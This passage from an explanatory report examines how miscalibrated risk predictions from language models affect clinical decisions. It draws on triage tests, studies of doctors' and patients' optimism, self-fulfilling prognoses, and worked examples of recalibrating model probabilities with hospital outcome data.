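The wording of the question may also affect the predictions. A model that tends to answer yes would predict too many deaths when asked whether patients will die, and too few when asked whether they will survive. When Amacher and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether patients would survive after cardiac arrest, its yes-or-no answers predicted too few deaths, which fits this pattern. Asking both questions about the same patients, and checking each set of answers against the actual deaths, would distinguish a tendency to say yes from pessimism.

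## What a tilted prediction does to patient care

The argument that overoptimistic models harm patients has three premises: the model's estimate is tilted, the tilt is large enough to change a decision, and somebody acts on the result. On the first premise, the evidence in earlier sections shows tilts in both directions. The other two often fail, because many errors leave the decision unchanged and people often don't follow a chatbot's advice. When all three hold, a pessimistic tilt can do as much harm as an optimistic one.

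### When an error changes a decision

A doctor who isn't sure whether a patient needs a treatment has to weigh the harm of treating someone who doesn't need it (H) against the benefit of treating someone who does (B). If the probability that the patient needs it is p, treatment is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal at the decision threshold:

threshold = H / (H + B)

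Suppose a treatment does 1 unit of harm to a patient who doesn't need it and 9 units of good to one who does. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. If the harm and the benefit were equal, the threshold would be 50%.

Suppose a model's estimates are six percentage points too low. A patient with a true risk of 14% gets an estimate of 8% and goes untreated. Treating 100 such patients would have brought 14 × 9 = 126 units of benefit and 86 units of harm, so leaving them untreated forgoes a net benefit of 40 units. A patient with a true risk of 40% gets an estimate of 34%, which is still far above the threshold, so the same error doesn't change the doctor's decision to treat.

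A six-point optimistic tilt changes the decision only for patients with a true risk between 10% and 16%. For these patients the benefit of treatment is only slightly greater than the harm, so a small tilt does little damage. But doubling the tilt doubles both the range of risks at which the decision changes and the average loss per affected patient. If patients are spread evenly across risk levels, the total damage is four times as large.

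For some decisions, a bad prognosis leads to less treatment instead of more. A patient with a high risk of sepsis gets antibiotics, but a patient with little chance of waking from a coma may have life support withdrawn. An overoptimistic prediction can therefore lead to too little treatment in the first case and too much in the second.

| Error in the prediction | Decision where high risk leads to more treatment | Decision where a poor outlook leads to less treatment |
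|---|---|---|
| Too optimistic | The patient misses a treatment they need | The patient has burdensome treatment with little chance of benefit |
| Too pessimistic | The patient has needless treatment or worry | Doctors give up on a patient who could have recovered |

Harm also depends on what the model replaces. A tilted model could still improve decisions if the doctor's or patient's own estimate was worse.

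### Optimism among doctors and patients

Doctors are often too hopeful about patients who are close to death. *Physicians' clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients* (Hoesseini, Offerman and colleagues, 2020) compared physicians' predictions with the actual survival of 191 people with incurable cancer in Rotterdam. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 25% or two weeks of the actual survival. The physicians overestimated survival for 59% of the patients, underestimated it for 23% and were correct for 18%. Among the patients whose survival they overestimated, the median prediction was 20 weeks and the median survival was six weeks.

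But the median prediction was also 20 weeks in the other two groups, and the predictions had almost no correlation with how long patients lived (0.04). Hoesseini and colleagues suggest that the average survival in an earlier study, five months, may have influenced the physicians, since it is close to 20 weeks. Average survival is usually longer than the median, so a physician who predicts the average for everyone will overestimate survival for most patients. Some of the apparent optimism may therefore come from not knowing which patients would die soon, a problem that language models share.

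Some published figures exaggerate doctors' optimism. Chow, James and colleagues (2011), in *Validation of a Predictive Model for Survival in Patients With Advanced Cancer*, cite a trial in which physicians predicted a median survival of 12 months and patients lived a median of 6.5. The 6.5-month figure covers only the 618 patients who had died. In their own analysis of all 908 patients, median survival was 42 weeks (nearly ten months), which reduces the gap from five and a half months to just over two. They also cite a review of eight studies of terminally ill cancer patients, in which the median prediction was 42 days and the median survival was 29.

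Patients can be too hopeful even when their doctors are not. Weeks, Cook and colleagues (1998), in *Relationship between cancer patients' predictions of prognosis and their treatment preferences*, studied 917 adults in hospital with advanced lung or colon cancer. The patients overestimated their chances of living six months, while their physicians estimated them quite accurately. Patients who expected to live at least six months were more likely to prefer life-extending treatment over comfort care than patients who saw at least a 10% chance of dying sooner (odds ratio 2.6). If half of the less hopeful patients preferred life-extending treatment, that ratio would mean 72% of the more hopeful ones did.

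Chow and colleagues describe this result by saying that overoptimistic patients are 8.5 times more likely to favour aggressive care. That figure is also an odds ratio, and it applies only to patients who put their chance of surviving six months above 90% when their physicians put it at 10% or less.

The patients who preferred life-extending treatment were more likely to receive aggressive care, but they lived no longer once Weeks and colleagues allowed for known differences in prognosis. This is consistent with optimism leading people to choose treatment that doesn't help them. The cause could also run the other way, if people determined to fight the disease convince themselves that their prognosis is better than it is. Weeks and colleagues observed patients without changing anyone's beliefs, so their study can't distinguish between these explanations.

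The evidence that optimism shortens lives is weaker. In *Understanding of Prognosis and Estimation of Mortality in Ambulatory Patients*, Cascino, Herron and colleagues (2026) asked 296 people with heart failure how long they expected to live and divided each answer by the estimate from an established risk formula. A third gave an answer at least one and a half times the formula's estimate, but 29% gave one less than half of it. The median ratio was 1.0, so the group as a whole had no clear tilt relative to the formula. The formula itself tends to overestimate survival, so more patients may have been too hopeful than these figures show.

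Over the next two years, 20% of the optimistic patients died, compared with 12% of those whose answers were close to the formula's and 9% of the pessimistic ones. After adjustment for other differences, the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic groups could have been due to chance. The difference was statistically significant only when Cascino and colleagues compared the optimistic patients with the other two groups combined, which they decided to do after seeing the survival curves.

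The optimistic patients were also sicker to begin with. The formula gave them an average of 6.6 years to live, compared with 11.6 years for the pessimistic group. The gap is partly a result of the method, because dividing by a shorter life expectancy gives a higher ratio. The patients' own estimates had no relation to their risk of death. About the same share of each group received a heart pump or a transplant (20% of optimistic patients and 22% of pessimistic ones), although the researchers had suspected that hopeful patients would put off getting one.

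None of these studies involved a language model. They make it plausible that a chatbot's overoptimistic prognosis could lead a dying patient to choose aggressive treatment, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Fewer missed cases and more false alarms

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* directly compares a model's false reassurance with that of specialists. Delayed cerebral ischemia is a loss of blood supply to part of the brain in the days after a haemorrhage. GPT-5.5 Thinking and two experienced intensive care specialists rated the risk of this complication as low, moderate or high in 201 patients, 60 of whom developed it. They rated each patient three times, first using information from the first day, then adding information from the third day, and then from the fifth.

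| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Rated low-risk, among patients who developed the complication | 3% to 12% | 12% to 23% |
| Rated low-risk, among patients who did not | 31% | About 53% |
| AUC | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.76 |

The model gave less false reassurance mainly because it rarely called anyone low-risk. The specialists ranked patients by risk about as well as the model did, so they could probably have missed fewer cases by using a stricter cut-off for low risk.

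The published percentages allow an estimate of this caution's benefits and harms. In an average round, the model falsely reassured about four of the 60 patients who developed the complication, while one specialist falsely reassured about eight and the other about 12. But the model also withheld a low rating from about 32 more of the 141 patients who stayed well than either specialist did. For each false reassurance it avoided, it therefore raised about eight extra false alarms compared with the first specialist, or four compared with the second. By the threshold rule, the model's caution is worthwhile compared with both specialists if missing a case is more than eight times as bad as monitoring someone needlessly, and compared with neither if it is less than four times as bad.

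By the third round, the model slightly overestimated risk, so a prediction of 35% corresponded to an actual risk of about 28%. That error would change few decisions at a threshold of 10% but could change many at 30%.

### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care than needed. Under-triage is the optimistic mistake, although it can result from a high threshold for recommending urgent care as well as from a low estimate of risk.

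*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health feature that OpenAI added to its chatbot in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. Half the cases had a single correct answer, based on guidelines and the judgement of three physicians.

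In those clear cases, the chatbot under-triaged patients in 52% of its answers about emergencies and over-triaged them in 65% of its answers about people who could have stayed at home. It did much better on cases of intermediate urgency, answering correctly 93% of the time for patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 77% of the time for those who needed one within 48 hours.

The emergency figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. In another test, which used four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the chatbot missed none in 128 answers. Combining the two sets lowers the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%. Neither percentage estimates what share of real emergencies the chatbot would miss, because both depend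 on which emergencies the researchers chose.

The errors at the two ends of the scale don't show a general tilt either. The emergency department is the most urgent option and staying at home is the least, so every mistake about an emergency is under-triage and every mistake about a patient who can stay at home is over-triage. The pull towards the middle described in earlier sections would be enough to cause this pattern.

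The borderline cases are better evidence of a lean towards less urgent care, because two neighbouring answers were acceptable. The chatbot picked the less urgent one 61% of the time. When the choice was between a doctor within 48 hours and the emergency department, it picked the doctor 73% of the time. These choices suggest a fairly high threshold for sending people to hospital. The advice in borderline cases became less stable when family or friends played down the symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues say most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but the count was only 21 of 40.

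*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to this test, objects that the chatbot had to answer with a single letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. In ordinary use, it could have asked whether the asthma was getting worse, or advised waiting an hour and going to hospital if the inhaler didn't help. Single-letter answers also make it hard to tell whether the chatbot underestimated the danger or set too high a threshold for an emergency. In the asthma case, its explanation identified rising carbon dioxide as an early warning sign but still recommended waiting for an appointment, so it may have recognised the danger and set the threshold too high.

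Combining under-triage and over-triage in one number can hide under-triage, the more dangerous mistake. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) numbers the four levels of urgency from 1 to 4 and subtracts the correct level from the recommended one, so a positive result means over-triage. Scoring ChatGPT Health's answers about emergencies and patients who could stay at home this way gives an average of at least +0.26, which looks cautious even though the chatbot missed half of the emergencies. The psychiatric study avoids this by also reporting under-triage and over-triage separately at each level.

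*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* set a separate limit in advance for each kind of mistake. Its system, Personal Health Assistant, sorted simulated patients into three levels of urgency. To pass, it needed the upper end of the margin of error for each kind of mistake to be below the limit.

| Kind of mistake | Cases | Rate | Upper end of margin | Limit | Result |
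|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case sent to less urgent care | 28 of 406 | 6.9% | 9.8% | 5% | Failed |
| Non-urgent case sent to self-care | 56 of 305 | 18.4% | 23.2% | 15% | Failed |
| Any case sent to more urgent care than needed | 40 of 364 | 11.0% | 14.7% | 30% | Passed |

The system underestimated urgency 84 times and overestimated it 40 times. Its over-triage rate was well below the limit, so it had plenty of room to be more cautious. The limit for over-triage is six times the limit for under-triage, which reflects a judgement that missing an urgent case is more harmful than treating a case as urgent needlessly.

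### Whether people act on the advice

When a triage tool misses an emergency, its advice harms the patient only if the patient follows it, and people often don't follow such advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, cites a study in which 53% of the people a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. In another study, 60% of the people who received needlessly urgent advice intended to follow it. Across the reviewed studies, under-triage ranged from 2% to 17% and over-triage from 8% to 29%. No study reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage, but a tool can contribute to harm that nobody traces back to it.

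*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read about a medical problem, imagined having it at home, and chose one of five actions ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search.

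When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models chose the correct action 56% of the time on average and named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models chose the correct action less than 45% of the time and named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time. They did no better than people without the models at choosing an action, and worse at naming a condition.

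Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many users didn't include it in their final answer. The models also gave inconsistent advice: when two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

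Participants in every group, including the one without a chatbot, underestimated how urgent the problem was. An optimistic chatbot could reinforce this tendency, while a somewhat pessimistic one might offset it. The experiment showed little evidence of either effect. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 chose slightly more urgent care than people without a chatbot, but the difference could be due to chance.

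People respond to a model's answer when it is short and clear. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people non-medical yes-or-no reasoning questions. Participants stated how likely their answer was to be right, and some then saw a model's answer and could revise their own. Initially, participants overestimated their accuracy by about four percentage points.

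Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but it raised their confidence even more. Overconfidence roughly doubled, rising 4.2 points, when people saw only the answer, and nearly tripled, rising 7.6 points, when they also saw the model's confidence. Showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy. People who were least sure at the start changed the most, while those who were already confident barely changed.

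The two experiments are compatible because Sun's participants saw a yes or no answer to the exact question, whereas Bean's had to describe a medical problem and pick out the useful parts of a long reply. A doctor who sees a single risk percentage is probably more like Sun's participants, and a patient chatting with a model at home is probably more like Bean's. If doctors do become more confident after seeing a model's estimate, a falsely reassuring estimate could do extra harm by making a second test seem unnecessary. This is only a possibility, though, because Sun and colleagues measured overconfidence about answers to puzzles.

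Showing the model's confidence is unlikely to protect against this. In the brain haemorrhage study, GPT-5.5 Thinking's confidence averaged about 74% when its predictions were right and 73% when they were wrong, and about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong.

Neither experiment tested whether people follow good news more readily than bad news. If they do, an optimistic error would do more harm than a pessimistic error of the same size, even when both lead to the wrong decision. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to see estimates slightly too high or too low and recording what they choose.

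### The harm that pessimism does

Pessimistic predictions can do as much harm as optimistic ones. Missing a needed treatment often seems much worse than giving a needless one, but the decision threshold already accounts for that difference. In the earlier example, the benefit of a needed treatment was nine times the harm of a needless one, so the threshold was only 10%. If a model estimates a patient's 6% risk as 12%, the doctor treats the patient. Treating 100 such patients brings 6 × 9 = 54 units of benefit and 94 units of harm, a net loss of 40. Leaving 100 patients with a 14% risk untreated causes the same loss.

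Pessimism can do more total harm than optimism, because most patients have a low risk of most serious conditions. Suppose that 1,000 patients each have a 3% risk and a model predicts 12%. Treating them all helps 30 people and needlessly exposes 970 to side effects, for a net loss of 970 − 270 = 700 units. An optimistic error would not harm these patients, since they should go untreated anyway. A hospital that acted on the inflated risks of death described earlier could fill its intensive care beds with people who don't need them. Staff who see too many false alarms may also start to ignore real ones.

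Pessimism about survival can deprive people of treatment. A surgeon may decide against an operation for someone who seems to have only weeks to live. In the Rotterdam study, the patients whose survival physicians underestimated lived a median of 35 weeks, compared with a median prediction of 20. Pessimism may also be distressing in itself. Among the heart failure patients, 45% of the pessimistic group had symptoms of depression, compared with 13% of the optimistic group, though the depression may have caused their pessimism.

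### Predictions that make themselves true

The most serious pessimistic mistakes can be impossible to detect afterwards. Suppose 100 people are in a coma after cardiac arrest, and 20 of them would recover with continued treatment. A model gives each a 2% chance of recovery, their doctors withdraw life support, and all 100 die. The records show two predicted recoveries and no actual ones, so the model looks slightly too optimistic, although its estimates were 18 points too pessimistic. A model that had correctly given each patient a 20% chance would look 20 points too optimistic against the same records.

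Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, examined the records of 2,497 people treated after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody can know whether they would have recovered, because doctors limited or withdrew treatment or something else, such as organ failure, intervened first. Developers have often counted all such patients as having had a bad outcome. A prediction model trained on those records largely learns when doctors stopped treatment, rather than which patients could have recovered. If doctors then use its predictions to decide when to stop treatment, they repeat the earlier decisions, and the predictions seem to support those decisions independently.

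For each of the 1,429 patients, Shen and colleagues used three to five experts' estimates of how likely the patient would have been to regain consciousness and leave hospital if treatment had continued. They compared several conventional prediction models, none of which was a language model. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could give quite different estimates for the 1,429, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. When the researchers trained their own model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate for the patients with known outcomes. The experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to stop treatment, so their estimates can't show which model is right.

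A correct warning can also look wrong if it leads to treatment that prevents the outcome. Suppose a patient has a 30% risk of dying without prompt treatment, and treatment lowers the risk to 10%. If a model estimates 30% and the doctors respond, only 10% of such patients will die, and the model will look too pessimistic by 20 percentage points. The same thing can happen when researchers test a model on old records, because the doctors at the time had often noticed the danger and treated it. This could partly explain why models in hospital studies predicted more deaths than occurred, if they estimated how dangerous an illness was without allowing for the care that followed.

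## Correcting a tilt and checking a model before use

A hospital that knows what happened to its past patients can remove most of a model's tilt with simple arithmetic, without retraining the model. MedJev, the laptop model that predicted twelve times too many deaths, had an average calibration error below one percentage point after such a correction. But each correction applies only to the question, prompt and group of patients it was made for. Remedies that don't need outcome data have had small or uncertain effects.

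### Recalibration step by step

Recalibration means adjusting a model's probabilities with local outcome data so that they match observed frequencies. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Run the model on past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows.
2. Convert each predicted risk to log-odds, and find the one number that, added to all of them, makes the predicted number of deaths equal the actual number. This number is the shift.
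3. Add the shift to the log-odds of each new prediction and convert the result back to a probability.
4. Test the corrected probabilities on patients who played no part in step 2, because any correction looks good on the data that produced it.

Shifting predictions in log-odds keeps every probability between 0% and 100%. MedJev's predictions were 28.6 percentage points too high on average, but subtracting that amount from every prediction would turn a predicted risk of 10% into −18.6%, which is impossible.

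MedJev's two averages are enough for a rough version of the calculation. It predicted a 31.2% risk of death on average, and 2.6% of the patients died:

log-odds of 31.2% = ln(0.312 / 0.688) = −0.79

log-odds of 2.6% = ln(0.026 / 0.974) = −3.62

shift = −3.62 − (−0.79) = −2.83

Adding −2.83 to the log-odds is the same as dividing the odds by 17. A stated risk of 70% corresponds to odds of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. Dividing by 17 gives odds of 0.137, which is a probability of 0.137 / 1.137, or about 12%.

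| Stated risk | Risk after the shift |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5.6% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 90% | 35% |

Lee and colleagues published MedJev's prediction for an invented patient, an 81-year-old woman in intensive care with failing kidneys and low blood pressure. The model predicted an 86% risk of death, which the shift would lower to about 27%. That is still ten times the average risk, so she would remain near the top of any list of patients who need attention. The shift adds the same number to every patient's log-odds, so it doesn't change the order of the list or the AUC.

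Calculating the shift from the two averages gives only a first approximation. Suppose MedJev's average of 31.2% came from 700 patients with a predicted risk of 15% and 300 with a predicted risk of 69%. A shift of −2.83 would lower these risks to 1.0% and 11.6%, for a total of 42 predicted deaths, but only 26 patients died. The shift divides the higher risk by only 6 but the lower one by nearly 15, so the average stays too high. This happens whenever a downward shift is calculated from the averages and patients have different predictions. In this example the right shift is −3.35, which turns a stated 70% into about 8% instead of 12%. Software finds the right value by trying different shifts until the predicted and actual totals match.

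A shift corrects a tilt but not overconfidence. The split model in the first section predicted the right number of deaths overall, so its shift would be zero, yet 40% of the patients it put at 5% died. Correcting it requires a slope, a number that multiplies the log-odds. A slope of 0.14 turns its 5% into 40% and its 95% into 60%, which match the observed rates. Statisticians call the two-number version Platt scaling:

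new log-odds = shift + slope × old log-odds

The slope also preserves the ranking as long as it is positive. A negative slope would be a sign that the model ranks patients backwards, as Qwen3.5-2B did when predicting which patients would stay in hospital for more than a week (AUC 0.42).

### MedJev after recalibration

Lee and colleagues fitted Platt scaling separately for each yes-or-no outcome, using one set of patients from the Boston hospital, and tested it on other patients. The table compares the results with XGBoost's, their conventional classifier.

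| Outcome | MedJev's ECE before | MedJev's ECE after | XGBoost's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 28.6 points | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Readmission within 30 days | 27.2 points | 2.4 points | 4.6 points |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 19.1 points | 2.7 points | 5.9 points |
| Admission, predicted on arrival | 14.7 points | 4.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Admission, predicted two hours later | 8 points | 5 points | 4 points |

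According to the paper's abstract, 50 to 200 patients with known outcomes were enough to reduce the error for deaths to 0.7 points, but the detailed results show larger errors. With 50 patients, the error was about 3 points, slightly worse than the 2.6 points from predicting that nobody will die. This isn't surprising, because 50 patients at this hospital include about one death on average, and roughly a third of random samples that size would include none. With 200 patients, the error ranged from 1.4 to 6.4 points across the outcomes, so reaching 0.7 points probably took more than 200.

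The precision of the correction depends more on the number of deaths in the sample than on the number of patients. For a rare outcome, the margin of error of the shift is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. With 5 deaths, which would take about 200 patients at MedJev's hospital, the corrected odds could be wrong by a factor of 2.4 in either direction. With 26 deaths (1,000 patients) the factor is about 1.5, and with 100 deaths (3,800 patients) it is about 1.2.

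Corrections also did not carry over reliably between tasks. When Lee and colleagues adjusted MedJev's confidence using one set of exam questions, its ECE rose from 2.8 to 3.8 points on a second set and from 7.1 to 11.2 points on a set of diagnostic cases. Its ECE barely changed on a third set.

They did not test the correction for one patient outcome on another, but that would probably do harm. If MedJev's error for readmission was all pessimistic, as it was for death, its average prediction was about 48%, while 20.5% of patients were readmitted. The shift calculated above for deaths would lower that average to about 5%, replacing a pessimistic tilt with an optimistic one. The results come from a single hospital, so another hospital would need to fit its own correction.

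### Moving the cut-off instead

If staff need only a yes-or-no prediction, a hospital can change the cut-off without changing the scores. For each of the 11 cancers in their study, Zhan and colleagues found the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy in one group of patients and applied it to another group. Average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 86.5%, higher than with any of the prompts that included examples. The next table shows what the published averages imply for 1,000 patients, of whom 164 die.

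| Cut-off | Deaths predicted correctly | Deaths missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 136 | 28 | 221 | 75.1% |
| Fitted for accuracy | 59 | 105 | 30 | 86.5% |

The fitted cut-offs removed 191 false alarms but missed 77 more deaths, which is an improvement only if missing a death is less than about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the patients who died and those who survived, fell from 75% to 65%. The share of patients predicted to die fell from 36% to 9%. The actual share was 16%, so the yes-or-no predictions went from too pessimistic to too optimistic.

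The problem is that these cut-offs were chosen to maximize accuracy, and Zhan and colleagues themselves advise against using them in clinics. A safer approach is to recalibrate the scores first, then set the cut-off with the threshold rule from the previous section.

### Training a model to give better probabilities

Developers can also try to correct probabilities during training. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) started from a problem with models that reason before they answer. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, whether each of 3,228 patients would die in hospital. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it never assigned its chosen answer a probability below 99.98%. In 72% of cases, the reasoning ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the answer repeated it. The reasoning also tended to mention evidence for only one outcome.

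Jang and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to write one paragraph of evidence for survival and another for death, then answer immediately without a verdict in between. The risk score is the probability the model assigns to the answer that means death. The model first learned from examples of such reasoning written by larger models. Then, during reinforcement learning, it wrote its own reasoning about patients with known outcomes, and training strengthened whatever led to better scores.

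Across five datasets, four on deaths in hospital and one on sepsis, the average ECE fell from 18.0 points after the first stage to 3.8 points after the second. The average AUC rose only from 0.868 to 0.873, so reinforcement learning mainly corrected the probabilities rather than the ranking.

The training objective had two parts. One rewarded the model for giving patients who died higher scores than patients who survived. Adding the same number to everyone's log-odds would leave this reward unchanged, so it can't correct a tilt. The correction must have come from the other part, which penalised the model for assigning a low probability to what happened.

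Some of the error after the first stage probably came from training, because the researchers had included extra examples of the rarer outcome, which makes that outcome seem more common than it is. A simple shift in the predictions might have removed much of this error with far less effort, but the paper's main results don't include that comparison.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, used small clinical language models that produce a risk score from a patient's notes and don't chat. They first trained BioGPT to predict each outcome, then trained 32 small classifiers on its internal representation of the notes and averaged their predictions. In this second stage, CURA penalizes predictions that are confident and wrong, and predictions that stray from the rate at which the outcome occurred among the 100 or 200 most similar patients. The second penalty is weak because the similar patients'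 outcomes make up at most 1% of the training target.

The next table shows the Brier scores (lower is better) for BioGPT with and without these penalties. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the score for predicting the average risk for every patient.

| Outcome | Rate | Without CURA | With CURA | Same risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
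| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Intensive care for over a day | 2.50% | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

CURA improved the score for every outcome, but the model never did better than assigning every patient the same risk. It still has some use, because it ranked patients well for the two kinds of death after discharge, with an AUC of 0.89 for both. Its probabilities were poor, probably because the researchers gave the rarer outcome extra weight in training, which inflates predicted risks. Recalibration would probably help here too.

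Wang and colleagues also measured false reassurance, which they defined as the share of patients with the outcome for whom the model had predicted a low risk with high certainty. CURA had the lowest rate for four of the five outcomes. However, they calculated certainty from the predicted risk, so any patient with a predicted risk below about 1.3% met both conditions. A model could therefore do well on this measure by predicting a higher risk for everyone. They made a fairer comparison for deaths within seven days by assuming each method cleared the same number of patients without a doctor's review. CURA still missed fewer deaths over most of the range.

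Both methods require thousands of patient records and access to the model's internal workings. A hospital with a commercial chatbot usually can't use either method, but it can still recalibrate the probabilities the chatbot gives.

### Remedies that need no patient outcomes

The simplest remedy is to include the base rate in the prompt. The models that Cho and Koshiyama tested repeated a stated probability without error, but a doctor needs the model to adjust the base rate for each patient. A model that repeated "2.6%" for everyone would be right on average but would no longer rank patients by risk. The examples that Zhan and colleagues added to the prompt had a milder version of this effect.

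It is safer for a hospital to use the base rate to adjust the model's predictions than to put it in the prompt. The shift in the worked example needs only the model's average prediction and the overall death rate, so the hospital wouldn't have to link predictions to individual outcomes. The shift also keeps patients ranked in the same order. But the death rate must describe the same kind of patients, and without individual outcomes the hospital can't fit a slope or check whether predictions for some groups are still too low.

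A cut-off based only on the scores did not work. Zhan and colleagues predicted death for every patient whose score was above the average for their type of cancer. The model still predicted death for 36% of patients, and accuracy was 74.7%, slightly lower than with the ordinary cut-off.

Averaging a model's answers about the good and the bad outcome does not remove the tilt, as the section on tests without outcomes explained. Jang and colleagues found small effects from adding one sentence that told models to weigh the evidence for survival and for death before deciding. They estimated each patient's risk as the share of ten answers that predicted death.

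| Model | ECE, ordinary prompt | ECE, both sides | AUC, ordinary prompt | AUC, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.6 points | 20.5 points | 0.760 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 points | 57.5 points | 0.693 | 0.708 |

The extra sentence costs almost nothing, so it may be worth including, but it left most of the error in place.

Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0 (the published figures are rounded). They describe this drop as about a third of the model's Skew of +10.0 and conclude that a warning can't erase the bias.

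That comparison mixes two scales. Skew adds two average answers, so its change depends on how each one moved. If the warning lowered the answers about success by 3.6 points and left those about failure alone, Skew fell by 3.6, which is the paper's "third". If it lowered both by 3.6 points, Skew fell by 7.2, or by nearly three-quarters. If it lowered the success answers and raised the failure answers by the same amount, Skew did not change, even though the model became more pessimistic. The paper doesn't report Skew after the warning, so it doesn't show which happened.

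It also doesn't show whether the warning made the estimates more accurate, because the scenarios have no real outcomes. For hospital deaths, the same warning could make predictions worse by leading a model that already predicts too many deaths to predict even more. Real outcomes are needed to tell whether a model's estimates should be raised or lowered.

### What to check before use

A model's stated probability may be how often an event occurs in its simulations, not how often it occurs in real patients. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) gives the example of models trained on health records, which generate possible futures for a patient. If 60 of 100 simulated futures include a readmission, the model reports a 60% risk. Even if the simulations were perfect, using 100 would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

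Stanford HAI proposes that developers test calibration, report results separately for rare and common events, and try the model on different populations without retraining it. It also recommends checking for administrative shortcuts, such as relying on a discharge code instead of the patient's condition. Zhan and colleagues checked for this by excluding patients who went to hospice care. The AUC fell only from 0.858 to 0.840, so the model wasn't relying mainly on hospice placement.

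Before trusting any prediction, a hospital should ask for the signed error in each important group of patients, because an overall average can hide opposite errors. Here is an invented example for a recalibrated model:

| Patients | Number | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 8,000 | 320 | 240 | +1 point |
| 75 and over | 2,000 | 180 | 260 | −4 points |
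| Everyone | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The model predicts exactly the right number of deaths overall, but it is too optimistic about older patients, who face the greatest danger, and too pessimistic about younger ones. A single shift applied to all predictions can't fix this, because it moves both groups in the same direction. The hospital would have to fit a separate shift for each group, which requires enough deaths in each to estimate the shift.

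The hospital should also fix the prompt and the model version before testing. In Zhan and colleagues' study, rewording the question nearly halved the number of predicted deaths, so a correction fitted to one wording would be wrong for the other. Lee and colleagues recorded a digital fingerprint of the code that turns MedJev's output into probabilities, and confirmed on a sample that their laptop and server versions gave exactly the same probabilities. A hospital can freeze an open model in this way, but the provider of a commercial model may change or withdraw it.

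Hospitals should repeat the check after any change to the model, the prompt, the format of the records, the patients or their treatment. For example, a new drug that halves the death rate would make an accurate model too pessimistic. Each check needs many patients. If a model predicts 26 deaths among 1,000 patients, anywhere from about 16 to 36 could occur by chance, so a small hospital might need years to notice a moderate tilt. The first check should take place before staff see the predictions, because acting on them can change the outcomes.

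Finally, the hospital should compare the language model with its existing risk scores on the same patients, and with giving everyone the average risk. It should also consider using the outcome data it collects for recalibration to train a conventional classifier. At the Boston hospital, about 100 to 200 patients were enough to train one that ranked patients as well as MedJev did for emergency admissions. Matching MedJev on readmissions took about 1,000. For deaths in hospital, no conventional classifier matched MedJev's ranking with up to 1,000 patients, so the case for a recalibrated language model is strongest there.
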